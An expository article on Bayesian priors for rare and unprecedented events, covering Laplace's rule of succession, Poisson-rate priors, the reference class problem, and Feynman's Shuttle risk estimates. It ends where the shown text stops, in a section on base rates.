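# Choosing Priors for Rare and Unprecedented Events

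## What a prior is and when it matters

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution that someone holds over an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to produce a second distribution, the posterior. People who start with quite different priors usually arrive at nearly the same posterior when they have plenty of data. But when an event has happened only a few times, or never, the data do little to reduce their disagreement, and the posterior can depend mostly on the prior.

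Many practical questions concern events with few or no past cases. Engineers estimate the chance that a new type of reactor will fail, drug regulators estimate the chance of a side effect that no trial patient has yet had, and forecasters estimate the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Counting past cases is not enough to answer these questions. If none of 20 patients has had the side effect, its observed frequency is zero, but few doctors would conclude that it cannot occur. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, calls it imprudent to draw such a definite conclusion from a small number of trials.

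### Bayes' rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a work of 1814, states the rule in words. Take each possible cause of what one has observed, and multiply the probability of the observation under that cause by the probability that the cause had beforehand. Then divide by the sum of the same products over all the causes. In symbols, with H for a hypothesis, D for the data and a bar for "given":

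P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ Σ P(D | H′) × P(H′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis H′ under consideration. P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the likelihood (the probability of the observed data if H is true), and P(H | D) is the posterior.

Laplace's own example is an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back and draws white again. The urn must hold either one ball of each colour or two white balls. The probability of drawing white twice is 1/4 if the balls are mixed and 1 if both are white. Laplace gives the two possibilities equal prior probabilities, so their posterior probabilities are 1/5 for mixed and 4/5 for both white. To find the probability that a third draw will also be white, he weights the chance of white under each possibility by its posterior probability, which gives 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. This average is the predictive probability,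 which is the number that matters for most decisions.

The prior affects the result even here. Suppose whoever filled the urn had tossed a fair coin for the colour of each ball. A mixed urn would then have been twice as probable as a white one before any draw. The same two draws would give posteriors of 1/3 for the mixed urn and 2/3 for the white one, and a predictive probability of 5/6.

### The Beta prior and its update

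Many events either happen or do not happen in each of a series of trials, such as flights, patients or years. The unknown is p, the chance that the event happens in a given trial, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If p is the same for every trial and the trials do not influence each other, the likelihood of r events in n trials is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

There is now one hypothesis for every value of p, so the prior is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. Statisticians often choose it from the Beta family, whose members are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ for two positive numbers a and b. The attraction is arithmetical. Multiplying a Beta curve by the likelihood only adds r to the first exponent and n − r to the second, so the posterior is another Beta curve:

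Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

One adds the events to a and the non-events to b. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and the predictive probability is the mean of the posterior:

P(event on the next trial) = (a + r)/(a + b + n)

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes took a Beta(a, b) prior to describe the knowledge of someone who had already seen a successes and b failures. On this reading, a is the number of virtual events the analyst adds to the count before any real ones arrive. Beta(1, 1) is flat, making every value of p equally plausible, and corresponds to one event and one non-event. Beta(1, 99) corresponds to one event and 99 non-events. Its mean is 1%, and it leaves a probability of only about 0.6% that p exceeds 5%.

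### Laplace's rule and the sunrise

With a = b = 1 the predictive probability becomes (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives it directly as a ratio of two integrals over all values of p from 0 to 1:

∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp

The lower integral is the probability of the record so far, averaged over the flat prior, and the upper integral is the same average for that record followed by one more event. For whole numbers s and t, the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ is s! t!/(s + t + 1)!. The upper integral is therefore (r + 1)!(n − r)!/(n + 2)! and the lower one is r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. Dividing the upper by the lower gives (r + 1)/(n + 2).

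The same result follows without calculus from a picture that goes back to Thomas Bayes, the English minister the rule is named after. A ball rolls along a table, equally likely to stop anywhere, and stays there as a marker. Five more balls roll the same way, and two stop to the left of the marker and three to the right. The six balls leave seven gaps, counting the two ends, and a seventh ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Three of the gaps are to the left of the marker, so the probability that the next ball stops on the left is 3/7, or (2 + 1)/(5 + 2).

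The rule's most famous application is to the sunrise. Zabell traces the example to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, added an appendix in which he imagined a person new to the world who sees the sun return day after day. Price calculated the odds that the chance of a return was better than even. Laplace calculated the chance of the next sunrise itself. He assumed that history began 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, earlier and obtained odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again.

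The naturalist Buffon had also offered an answer, which Laplace rejected. Buffon put the probability that the sun would fail to rise after n sunrises at 1 divided by 2ⁿ. After 20 sunrises that is about one in a million, whereas Laplace's rule gives one in 22. Both men used the same record, and their estimates differ only because they related it to the next day in different ways.

Laplace's figure has drawn much ridicule, some of it undeserved. He immediately added that the number would be incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Price had similarly warned that his own calculation assumed total prior ignorance of nature. The rule uses only a count of repetitions and a flat prior, which a person who knows some astronomy does not have.

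The rule also depends on p being constant. Laplace observed that if one changes the coin at every throw, past throws are no guide to the next. But the rule does not need an endless series of trials. Zabell notes that Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799, and C. D. Broad in 1918, obtained the same formula for draws without replacement from an urn with a finite number of balls, if every possible composition of the urn was equally probable beforehand.

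The flat prior has consequences that many people would not accept. Before the first trial, it puts the chance of the event at one half, whatever the event is. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that after n confirming cases in a row, the probability that the next n + 1 will all confirm is only 1/2, however large n is. Ten sunrises would leave an even chance that the sun fails to rise at least once in the following eleven days. The logician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, defended such results as minimum probabilities that other knowledge could raise.

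### How much of the answer comes from the prior

A rearrangement of the predictive probability separates the share of the prior from the share of the data:

(a + r)/(a + b + n) = w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w) × r/n, where w = (a + b)/(a + b + n)

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with weight w on the prior mean. *Posterior mean* (2026) calls a + b the effective sample size of the prior, since it enters the formula the same way n does. A Beta(1, 1) prior counts as much as two trials, and a Beta(1, 99) prior counts as much as a hundred.

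For common events, the prior soon has little weight. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, gives the example of three friends who estimate what share of films pass the Bechdel test, a simple check on how films portray women. Their priors are Beta(5, 11), Beta(1, 1) and Beta(14, 1), with means of 31%, 50% and 93%. After a sample in which 9 of 20 films pass, their estimates are 39%, 45% and 66%. If 46 of 99 films had passed instead, their estimates would have been 44%, 47% and 53%.

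The table applies the formula to two records, one long and full of events, the other short and empty.

| Prior | Prior mean | After 300 events in 1,000 trials | After no events in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 30.0% (prior weight 0.2%) | 4.5% (prior weight 9.1%) |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 27.4% (prior weight 9.1%) | 0.8% (prior weight 83.3%) |

With the long record, the choice of prior hardly matters for most purposes, even though Beta(1, 99) initially gave less than one chance in a trillion to p being above 30%. An analyst who saw such a result would still have good reason to ask what had been wrong with the prior. With the short record, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than five, so one analyst would expect about 45 events over the next 1,000 trials and the other about 8. A hospital or an insurer would prepare quite differently for each.

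The contrast comes from the likelihood. A record of 300 events in 1,000 trials is more than a trillion times as probable if p is 30% as it is if p is 20%, so the data rule out nearly all values outside a narrow range. Twenty trials without an event have a probability of 82% if p is 1%, 36% if p is 5% and 12% if p is 10%. All three values remain plausible, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. More trials would bring the estimates in this example closer together because both priors have the same number of virtual events, a. If priors differ in that number, their estimates can still differ by a large factor after a long record with no events.

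The prior has to come from somewhere other than the 20 trials. Objective Bayesians hold that a person's information determines which prior is reasonable, typically through a rule such as the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives that the information does not distinguish. Subjective Bayesians reject that principle and hold that people with the same information can reasonably start from different priors. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) distinguishes the two camps by whether they accept the principle of indifference.

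### Rare, unprecedented and unimagined events

When choosing a prior, an event counts as rare if it has been recorded a few times in many trials, such as a fault on 3 flights in 10,000. The observed frequency is then low but usable, and the few instances put some limit on how far reasonable estimates can diverge. An event is unprecedented if it has never been recorded. The observed frequency is then zero, so the weighted average reduces to the prior mean multiplied by the prior's weight.

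An event can be unprecedented and still fairly likely. If a new rocket has flown twice without loss, a failure would be unprecedented, but the chance of one on the third flight may well be 10% or more. An event also remains possible after a long record without it. Whether an event counts as rare or unprecedented also depends on which cases the record includes. The loss of a particular model of aircraft may be unprecedented even though many other aircraft have been lost.

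Both kinds of event have a name, so one can define p and put a prior on it, which is not possible for an event that nobody has thought of. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes such an event from one that people have considered and judged to have probability zero. His example is a naturalist in new terrain who expects black crows and stumbles on a giant panda. The naturalist had not judged pandas impossible there and may find their presence quite plausible afterwards, but had no earlier belief about them to update with Bayes' rule.

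De Morgan proposed a partial remedy in 1838 by reserving a category for kinds not yet seen. If t kinds are known at the outset and N observations have followed, his rule gives a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) that the next observation will be of a new kind. With ten known species and 100 sightings, that is 1 in 111, or 0.9%. Zabell shows that the rule is consistent and belongs to a family in which the reserved category can have any positive weight θ, making the probability of a new kind θ/(N + t + θ). A weight of 5 would raise the naturalist's figure to 4.3%. The weight is again a prior judgment, and the resulting probability covers all new kinds together. The rule gives no separate probability for a panda, or any other particular surprise, until someone has thought to describe it.

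## Defining the event and the trial

An analyst can count events only after deciding what counts as one. "An earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before the start of 2030" is a clear definition because it fixes the severity, the place and the deadline. "A major earthquake in Chile" would leave the count open to dispute. The severity threshold matters most when events are rare, because raising it can reduce the number of events in the record from several to none.

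The analyst must also decide what counts as one chance for the event to happen. Sometimes the choice is obvious, such as one aircraft flight or one patient taking a drug. But an earthquake or a pandemic can begin at any moment, so the record is a length of time with no natural division into trials. The analyst can divide it into decades, years or days, and Laplace's rule gives a different answer for each choice.

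### The quiet decade

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the problem with an imaginary region where seismographs have recorded no earthquake for ten years. Local architects want to know the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the past decade as one trial with no events, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3, for an earthquake in the next decade and 2/3 for another quiet decade.

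Her assistant Byron treats each year as a trial. He has ten quiet trials and needs ten more in a row. The chance that the first of them is quiet is 11/12. If it is, he has eleven quiet years behind him and the chance for the next is 12/13, and so on:

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

Byron's answer is therefore 52%, compared with Ada's 67%. Dividing the decade into N trials makes the same product equal to (N + 1)/(2N + 1). Monthly trials give 121/241, or 50.2%, and the result approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

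Two people with the same data can both use flat priors and still disagree, because their priors may be flat over different quantities. Before any data, a flat prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. A flat prior on the chance per year gives it a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. A flat prior on the chance per month gives it 1/121, so a seismologist who used that prior would start out almost certain of an earthquake within ten years.

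If each trial lasts d years and the past T years were quiet, then under Laplace's rule the chance that the next t years will also be quiet is (T + d)/(T + t + d). Choosing a trial of length d therefore has the same effect as adding d quiet years to the record. Ada's choice adds ten years to a record of ten, and Byron's adds one. After a quiet century, the difference would hardly matter. Ada would put the chance of another quiet decade at 91.7% and Byron at 91.0%.

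One could avoid the disagreement by applying the flat prior to a single natural unit and converting it to other units. Sevilla and Erdil attribute this proposal to Jonas Moss, and object that someone still has to choose the natural unit. Long trials also lose information, because a trial records only whether the event happened. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015, which count as three events if each trial is a year but only one if a single trial covers the 2010s.

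### The Poisson process

To avoid defining trials, analysts usually model the events as a Poisson process. Events then occur at a constant average rate of λ per year, and what happens in one period doesn't affect any other. Poulos (2019), in work on earthquake hazard in Chile, describes these assumptions as common in the field.

If t years are divided into N short slices, each with a λt/N chance of containing an event, the chance that no slice contains one is (1 − λt/N)ᴺ, which approaches exp(−λt) as N grows. At a rate of one event per 100 years, for example, the chance of ten years without an event is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%.

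In practice λ is unknown and needs a prior. Take one proportional to λᵃ⁻¹, where a is a positive number that counts virtual events, as it does in a Beta prior. The likelihood of T quiet years is exp(−λT), so the posterior is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−λT). Averaging exp(−λt) over the posterior gives the chance of no event in a further t years:

∫ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−λ(T + t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−λT) dλ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Substituting u = λT in the lower one turns it into Γ(a)/Tᵃ, where Γ(a) is the gamma function, a number that depends only on a. In the same way the upper integral becomes Γ(a)/(T + t)ᵃ. Γ(a) cancels, leaving

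P(no event in t, after none in T) = (1 + t/T)⁻ᵃ

If the record contains r events, the likelihood gains a factor of λʳ and the exponent changes from −a to −(a + r).

For a record without events, Sevilla and Erdil recommend the case a = 1, or (1 + t/T)⁻¹, which they call the time-invariant Laplace's rule. It gives the imaginary region a 1/2 chance of another decade without an event, the value that Laplace's rule approached as the trials got shorter.

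The prior λᵃ⁻¹ is a limiting case of the gamma family, which *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) uses for event counts of this kind. A full gamma prior has a second parameter, b, which adds b quiet years to T in the formula. Ada's prior is equivalent to a = 1 and b = 10, and Byron's to a = 1 and b = 1. The time-invariant rule resolves their dispute over b by setting b to zero.

### Why the time unit does not fix a

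A natural requirement is that the answer should be the same whether we measure time in years or days. Sevilla and Erdil first impose this requirement on the prior itself. They require c f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c, where f is the prior density and c is the factor that converts one unit into the other. Only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies this. *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic* attributes the same prior to Jaynes.

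The prior 1/λ, which corresponds to a = 0, fails when the record is empty. The posterior then has infinite weight near λ = 0, and the formula gives (1 + t/T)⁰ = 1, which would mean the event can never happen. A single event in the record would remove the problem, so Sevilla and Erdil add a virtual one.

One could instead add half a virtual event, or a tenth. Any positive number of virtual events, a, gives answers that do not depend on the unit of time, because the formula contains time only as the ratio t/T. Changing the unit multiplies a prior of λᵃ⁻¹ by a constant, which cancels when one divides the integrals. The choice of a still affects the forecast. After 80 quiet years, the chance of an event in the next ten is 11.1% with a = 1, 5.7% with a = 1/2 and 1.2% with a = 0.1. After 800 quiet years, the figures are 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.12%, so the highest is still about ten times the lowest.

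Sevilla and Erdil offer two derivations of a = 1. One takes the limit of Laplace's rule as the trials shrink, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. But Laplace's flat prior already contains one virtual event, and the limit preserves it.

The other derivation uses a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more prior weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. The hypotheses here are that the event first happens after k quiet steps, for each whole number k, and a standard way of writing k in binary gives each a weight of about 1/k². After N quiet steps, the chance of at least fN more is the total weight beyond (1 + f)N divided by the total weight beyond N, which comes to 1/(1 + f). This is the a = 1 rule with f in place of t/T. But the same steps with weights of 1/kᵃ⁺¹ would give (1 + f)⁻ᵃ, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a value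 for a.

Statisticians have defended several values of a. *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* lists a = 1 as the uniform prior and a = 1/2 as the Jeffreys prior. Kerman proposes a = 1/3 as a default, arguing that conventional choices influence the result most when events are few. In the example of 80 quiet years, a = 1/3 gives 3.9%. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) argues that a should be at least 1 when every count is zero, because with a smaller a the prior density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. The paper calls its criteria "rather speculative", and someone who thinks the event may be extremely rare could want a prior that rises this way near zero.

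The a = 1 rule is least reliable when the record is short. After one quiet year, it gives a 90% chance of an event within the next nine years, whatever the event is. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the forecast period is much longer than the record, and say it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In such cases, they prefer a prior that uses background information.

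### Records that start with the first event

Often nobody knows how far back a record is complete, so the analyst starts it at the earliest known event. For example, Sevilla and Erdil searched Wikipedia's list of epidemics for pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population and found three, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century. A record that starts with that plague is bound to contain at least one such pandemic. The plague shows that such pandemics are possible, but its presence in the record is no further evidence of how often they occur.

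Their correction leaves the first event out of the count. With S events in total and a record T years long, the chance of no event in the next t years becomes (1 + t/T)⁻ˢ, with an exponent of −S rather than −(S + 1). If the record starts 1,850 years ago, the correction lowers the chance of another such pandemic within a century from 19% to 15%.

Another remedy keeps the first event and moves the start of the record back. When k events fall at random within a period that ends today, the time since the earliest of them is on average k/(k + 1) of the whole period. Multiplying that time by (k + 1)/k therefore estimates the length of the whole period. Three pandemics in 1,850 years would then imply a record of about 2,470 years, and the chance for the next century is again 15%.

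Sevilla and Erdil also work through the Chilean earthquakes of 2010, 2014 and 2015, as of mid-2022. The gaps between them were roughly four years and one year, and seven more years had passed since the last. An earthquake after a gap of g years contributes λ exp(−λg) to the likelihood, and the seven years without one contribute exp(−7λ). The product is λ² exp(−12λ), which has two factors of λ rather than three because the first earthquake only marks the start of the first gap. Sevilla and Erdil generally advise adding a virtual event, but here they use the prior 1/λ without one. The table shows the chance of another such earthquake before 2030 with and without the virtual event.

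| Start of the record | Later earthquakes in the record | Without a virtual event (a = 0) | With one virtual event (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | no usable answer | 52% |
| 2010 | 2 | 62% | 77% |
| 1906 | 13 | 56% | 58% |

With two later earthquakes, the virtual event adds 15 percentage points. With thirteen, it adds less than three.

### Trials that are not independent

The Poisson formula treats each year of the record as separate evidence, which overstates what an analyst knows when events influence each other or share a cause. One large earthquake can set off many aftershocks. Counting each aftershock as a new event would make the rate look higher and more certain than it is, so seismologists often remove aftershocks from a catalogue before they estimate a rate. Trials without an event can also depend on each other. If a thousand computers run the same program for a day without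 a fault, and the only likely fault is one that a particular date will trigger in all of them, the thousand trials provide little more evidence than one.

Dependence between events shows in their spacing. In a Poisson process, the variance of yearly counts roughly equals their mean. Clustering produces a larger variance, with many short gaps and a few very long ones, and regular spacing produces a smaller one. Poulos tested a catalogue of Chilean earthquakes after removing aftershocks and found that it only partly fitted a Poisson process with a constant rate.

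*The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* explains that when events cluster, the dates of past events improve the forecast. Davis and colleagues asked in 1989 whether a longer quiet period can mean a longer expected wait for the next earthquake, and the paper takes up their question. Both clustering and uncertainty about the rate can have this effect. Under the a = 1 rule, the chance of an event in the next ten years is 50% after ten quiet years and 11% after 80. The model assumes a constant rate and no memory, so the chance is lower only because the longer quiet period lowers the estimate of that rate.

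A record with no events has no spacing to examine, so an analyst can judge independence only from knowledge of the causes. A record with some events may still have too few for a test. Beauval, Hainzl and Scherbaum (2006) report that seismologists use models with long-term cycles in some highly active regions where they know the faults well, but rely almost exclusively on the Poisson process for long-term behaviour in regions with few earthquakes. The Poisson process is the simplest of these models, and regions with few earthquakes provide the least data for checking it.

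### Rates that change

A rate can change because of the process itself. If strain builds up along a fault, an earthquake becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. Seismologists describe this with renewal models, in which the chance of an event depends on the time since the previous one. *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown* (2015) compares such models with the Poisson process. For typical parameter values, the renewal probabilities are more than 10% higher than the Poisson ones once the forecast period exceeds about 20% of the average interval between earthquakes. In the extreme case where earthquakes come exactly every 200 years and nobody knows the date of the last one, the chance of one in the next 40 years is 40/200, or 20%, compared with 18.1% for a Poisson process with the same average interval.

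A rate can also change because the number of opportunities changes. Suppose an airline made 1,000 flights a year for ten years without an accident and now makes 5,000 a year. With a = 1 and time measured in years, the chance of an accident in the coming year is 1/11, or about 9%. Measured in flights, the record is 10,000 and the coming year adds 5,000, so the chance is 1/3, or about 33%. The time-invariant rule gives the same answer in different units only if they differ by a constant factor, as years and days do. The analyst therefore has to choose the measure in which the rate is closest to constant, which for accidents is probably flights. Analysts face the same choice with AGI, for which the researcher Tom Davidson has counted trials in research effort and computing power as well as in years.

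If the rate is changing, events cluster towards one end of the record, or its two halves give clearly different rates. Better detection can produce the same pattern, since an old chronicle may omit events that modern instruments would register. If the record contains no events, the only sign of a changing rate may be a known change in conditions, such as an airline's growth.

### Start dates chosen after seeing the data

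In the Chilean table, with a = 1, starting the record in 2010 gives a 77% chance of another earthquake before 2030, and starting it in 1906 gives 58%. Leaving out the first event does not remove this difference. The record starting in 2010 covers an unusually busy period, and an analyst who chose it for that reason would overestimate the rate. At the average rate since 1906, a period of that length would contain three or more such earthquakes roughly one time in six, so the recent run is only weak evidence that the rate has risen.

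The opposite error is to start just after a run of events and present the quiet period that follows as the whole record. In either case, the start date coincides with an event or a change in how often events occur, and moving the date changes the estimate sharply. It is better to choose a start date for a reason that does not depend on the events, such as the year a seismic network began operating or reliable death registers became available.

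## Choosing a reference class

After choosing the start date, the analyst has to decide which past cases to count. An airline that wants to know the accident risk of a new aircraft could count flights by that model, by every model from the same manufacturer, or by all passenger jets. Each group has its own accident rate. The group the analyst uses is the reference class, and the frequency of the event within it is the base rate.

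### One case in many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn observed that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but benefited nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics could be true, but they would support opposite advice for an English patient with consumption.

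*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A man of forty has tuberculosis, and we want to know the probability of his death. The death rate for men of forty differs from the rate for people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the solution was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." So if we had a reliable death rate for forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, we would use it instead of the other two.

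His rule doesn't help if two classes merely overlap and nobody has reliable figures for the overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025) formally define the conflict in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Let F be the outcome, and let S₁ and S₂ be two classes that both contain the individual. The problem arises when neither class lies inside the other and P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂). Sampling can estimate these two probabilities, but not a probability for the individual alone.

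In one example, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the 99%, because the other two classes are narrower, but it cannot choose between 10% and 33%. These particular counts show that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers unless he was counted in both groups, and only ten people paid. If 20 people had paid, the conflict between 10% and 33% would remain.

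Reichenbach believed that no formula could resolve such a conflict and that one had to gather data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, proposes a formula anyway. Pair every member of the first class with every member of the second, and keep only the pairs in which both members have the property or both lack it. If the property has frequencies r₁ and r₂ in the two classes, its frequency among the remaining pairs is

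r₁r₂ ÷ [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. 60% of residents in south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of third-floor residents do. The formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning one.

For rare events the formula can be badly wrong. If an event has a frequency of 1% in each of two classes, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 9,802. But if the frequency in the whole population is also 1%, belonging to either class is uninformative, and the answer should presumably stay near 1%. The formula in effect starts from even odds, so it counts each 1% as strong evidence against the event. Dividing the combined odds by the odds in the whole population corrects this, provided that the two classes supply independent evidence.

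### The problem for other theories of probability

Frequentists identify the probability of an event with its frequency in a class, so for them a single event has no probability until someone picks the class. Critics have often considered this fatal to frequentism. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main theories of probability face versions of the same problem.

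The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how one divides the possibilities. The logical theory defines it as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one includes. The propensity theory defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and one can describe the same set-up in more or less detail.

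Subjectivists, who define a probability as a person's degree of belief, also face the reference class problem if they require beliefs to match known frequencies, because they have to specify which frequencies. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent, they avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that they then offer no reason to act on one consistent set of beliefs rather than another. He prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the man's chance of death given his age and his chance given his illness are both legitimate, and there is no further fact about his real chance. This doesn't settle which of the two his doctor should act on.

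A Bayesian can reply that the doctor should estimate the probability of death given everything she knows about the man, including his age and illness. This is right in principle, but nobody has a frequency for so specific a description, so the number has to come partly from the doctor's prior. *The propensity theory* (2007) offers another reply by restating propensities in terms of a causal model. An analyst who knows the causes of an event has a good reason to group cases by those causes, but people often disagree about the causes of unprecedented events.

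Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics cannot solve the problem for a single individual, but argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of readmission and another gives the same patients 30%. Those patients are themselves a reference class, so if 280 of them return, the hospital can reject the first model. When two models disagree widely about a large share of patients, the outcomes will therefore count against at least one of them. A health insurer can use this method, but someone estimating the chance of an event that has never happened usually can't, because there are too few outcomes to compare with the predictions.

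### Resemblance and sample size

An insurer estimating the chance that a particular customer will die within a year won't find past customers identical to her in every way, so it has to include people who differ from her. Allowing more differences makes the class larger, but its members are, on the whole, less like her.

A small reference class gives an imprecise estimate of a rare event's rate. If the true rate is 4%, the observed frequency in a class of 25 has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/25), or about 3.9 percentage points, and there is a 36% chance that the class contains no events. With 2,500 members, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. A class of 2,500 would estimate the 4% rate about as accurately as the class of 25 even if its own true rate were nearly 8%. When events are rare, an analyst can therefore accept cases that are a good deal less similar to the one in question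 to get a larger class.

Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that a precise frequency for a broad class often supports a precise estimate for a narrower class within it, so the choice is not always between using the narrow class and ignoring it. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng instead applies statistical model selection to court cases, where each side has an interest in the class that favours it. Model selection methods typically reward a finer classification for fitting past data better and penalise it for its extra complexity. But they need past outcomes to compare classifications, and rare events provide few.

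### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

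The dispute was partly about which past flights were relevant. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type the Shuttle used as boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman adjusted this figure for the Shuttle. Because some of the failures happened on the first few flights of a new design, before engineers had found and fixed its faults, he suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

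NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Engineers may well take more care with a crewed vehicle, which could justify a separate reference class. But the size of any improvement would have to be estimated from evidence, and the Shuttle's 24 successful missions before *Challenger* provided little. If the true risk of failure were 1 in 100 per mission, there would still be a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row.

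The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them. The table compares that record with each estimate.

| Estimate | Risk per mission | Expected losses in 135 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters, at the rate for all solid-fuel rockets | 2 in 25 | 11 |
| Boosters, at Feynman's rate for mature rockets | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
| Boosters, at 1 in 100 each with special care | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
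| Whole vehicle, engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 |
| Whole vehicle, management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |

The observed rate is 1 in 68. The probability of exactly two losses is 25% if the risk was 1 in 50 and 24% if it was 1 in 100, so the record hardly distinguishes between them. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the probability is less than one in a million. But Feynman already knew about *Challenger*, so the 110 missions that followed are a fairer test. One of them ended in the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those 110 missions was about 0.1% using management's figure and 67% using the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

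The estimate of 1 in 50 was meant for booster failures alone, and it came close to the shuttle's total failure rate partly because other components added risks that it left out. A booster seal failed on *Challenger*, but *Columbia* broke up because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing. The boosters, which NASA redesigned after *Challenger*, therefore failed once in 270 uses. That rate fits Feynman's most favourable estimate and is far better than the average for solid-fuel rockets.

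Feynman's estimate of the main engines' failure rate depended on how much of their history he counted. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, which is a rate of 1 in 31 per engine per mission of about 500 seconds. Only three of those failures occurred in the second half of that time, which gives 1 in 83. Feynman judged that engineers had probably solved many of the known problems, and guessed that at least one new surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. That gave him 1 in 500, before adding anything for known faults that remained. Each reduction assumes that the repairs worked. For the total risk from the engines, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA management 1 in 100,000.

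### The case for starting from base rates

Psychologists have found that people tend to neglect base rates even when a suitable reference class is available. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they rely on plans and scenarios. Forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view.

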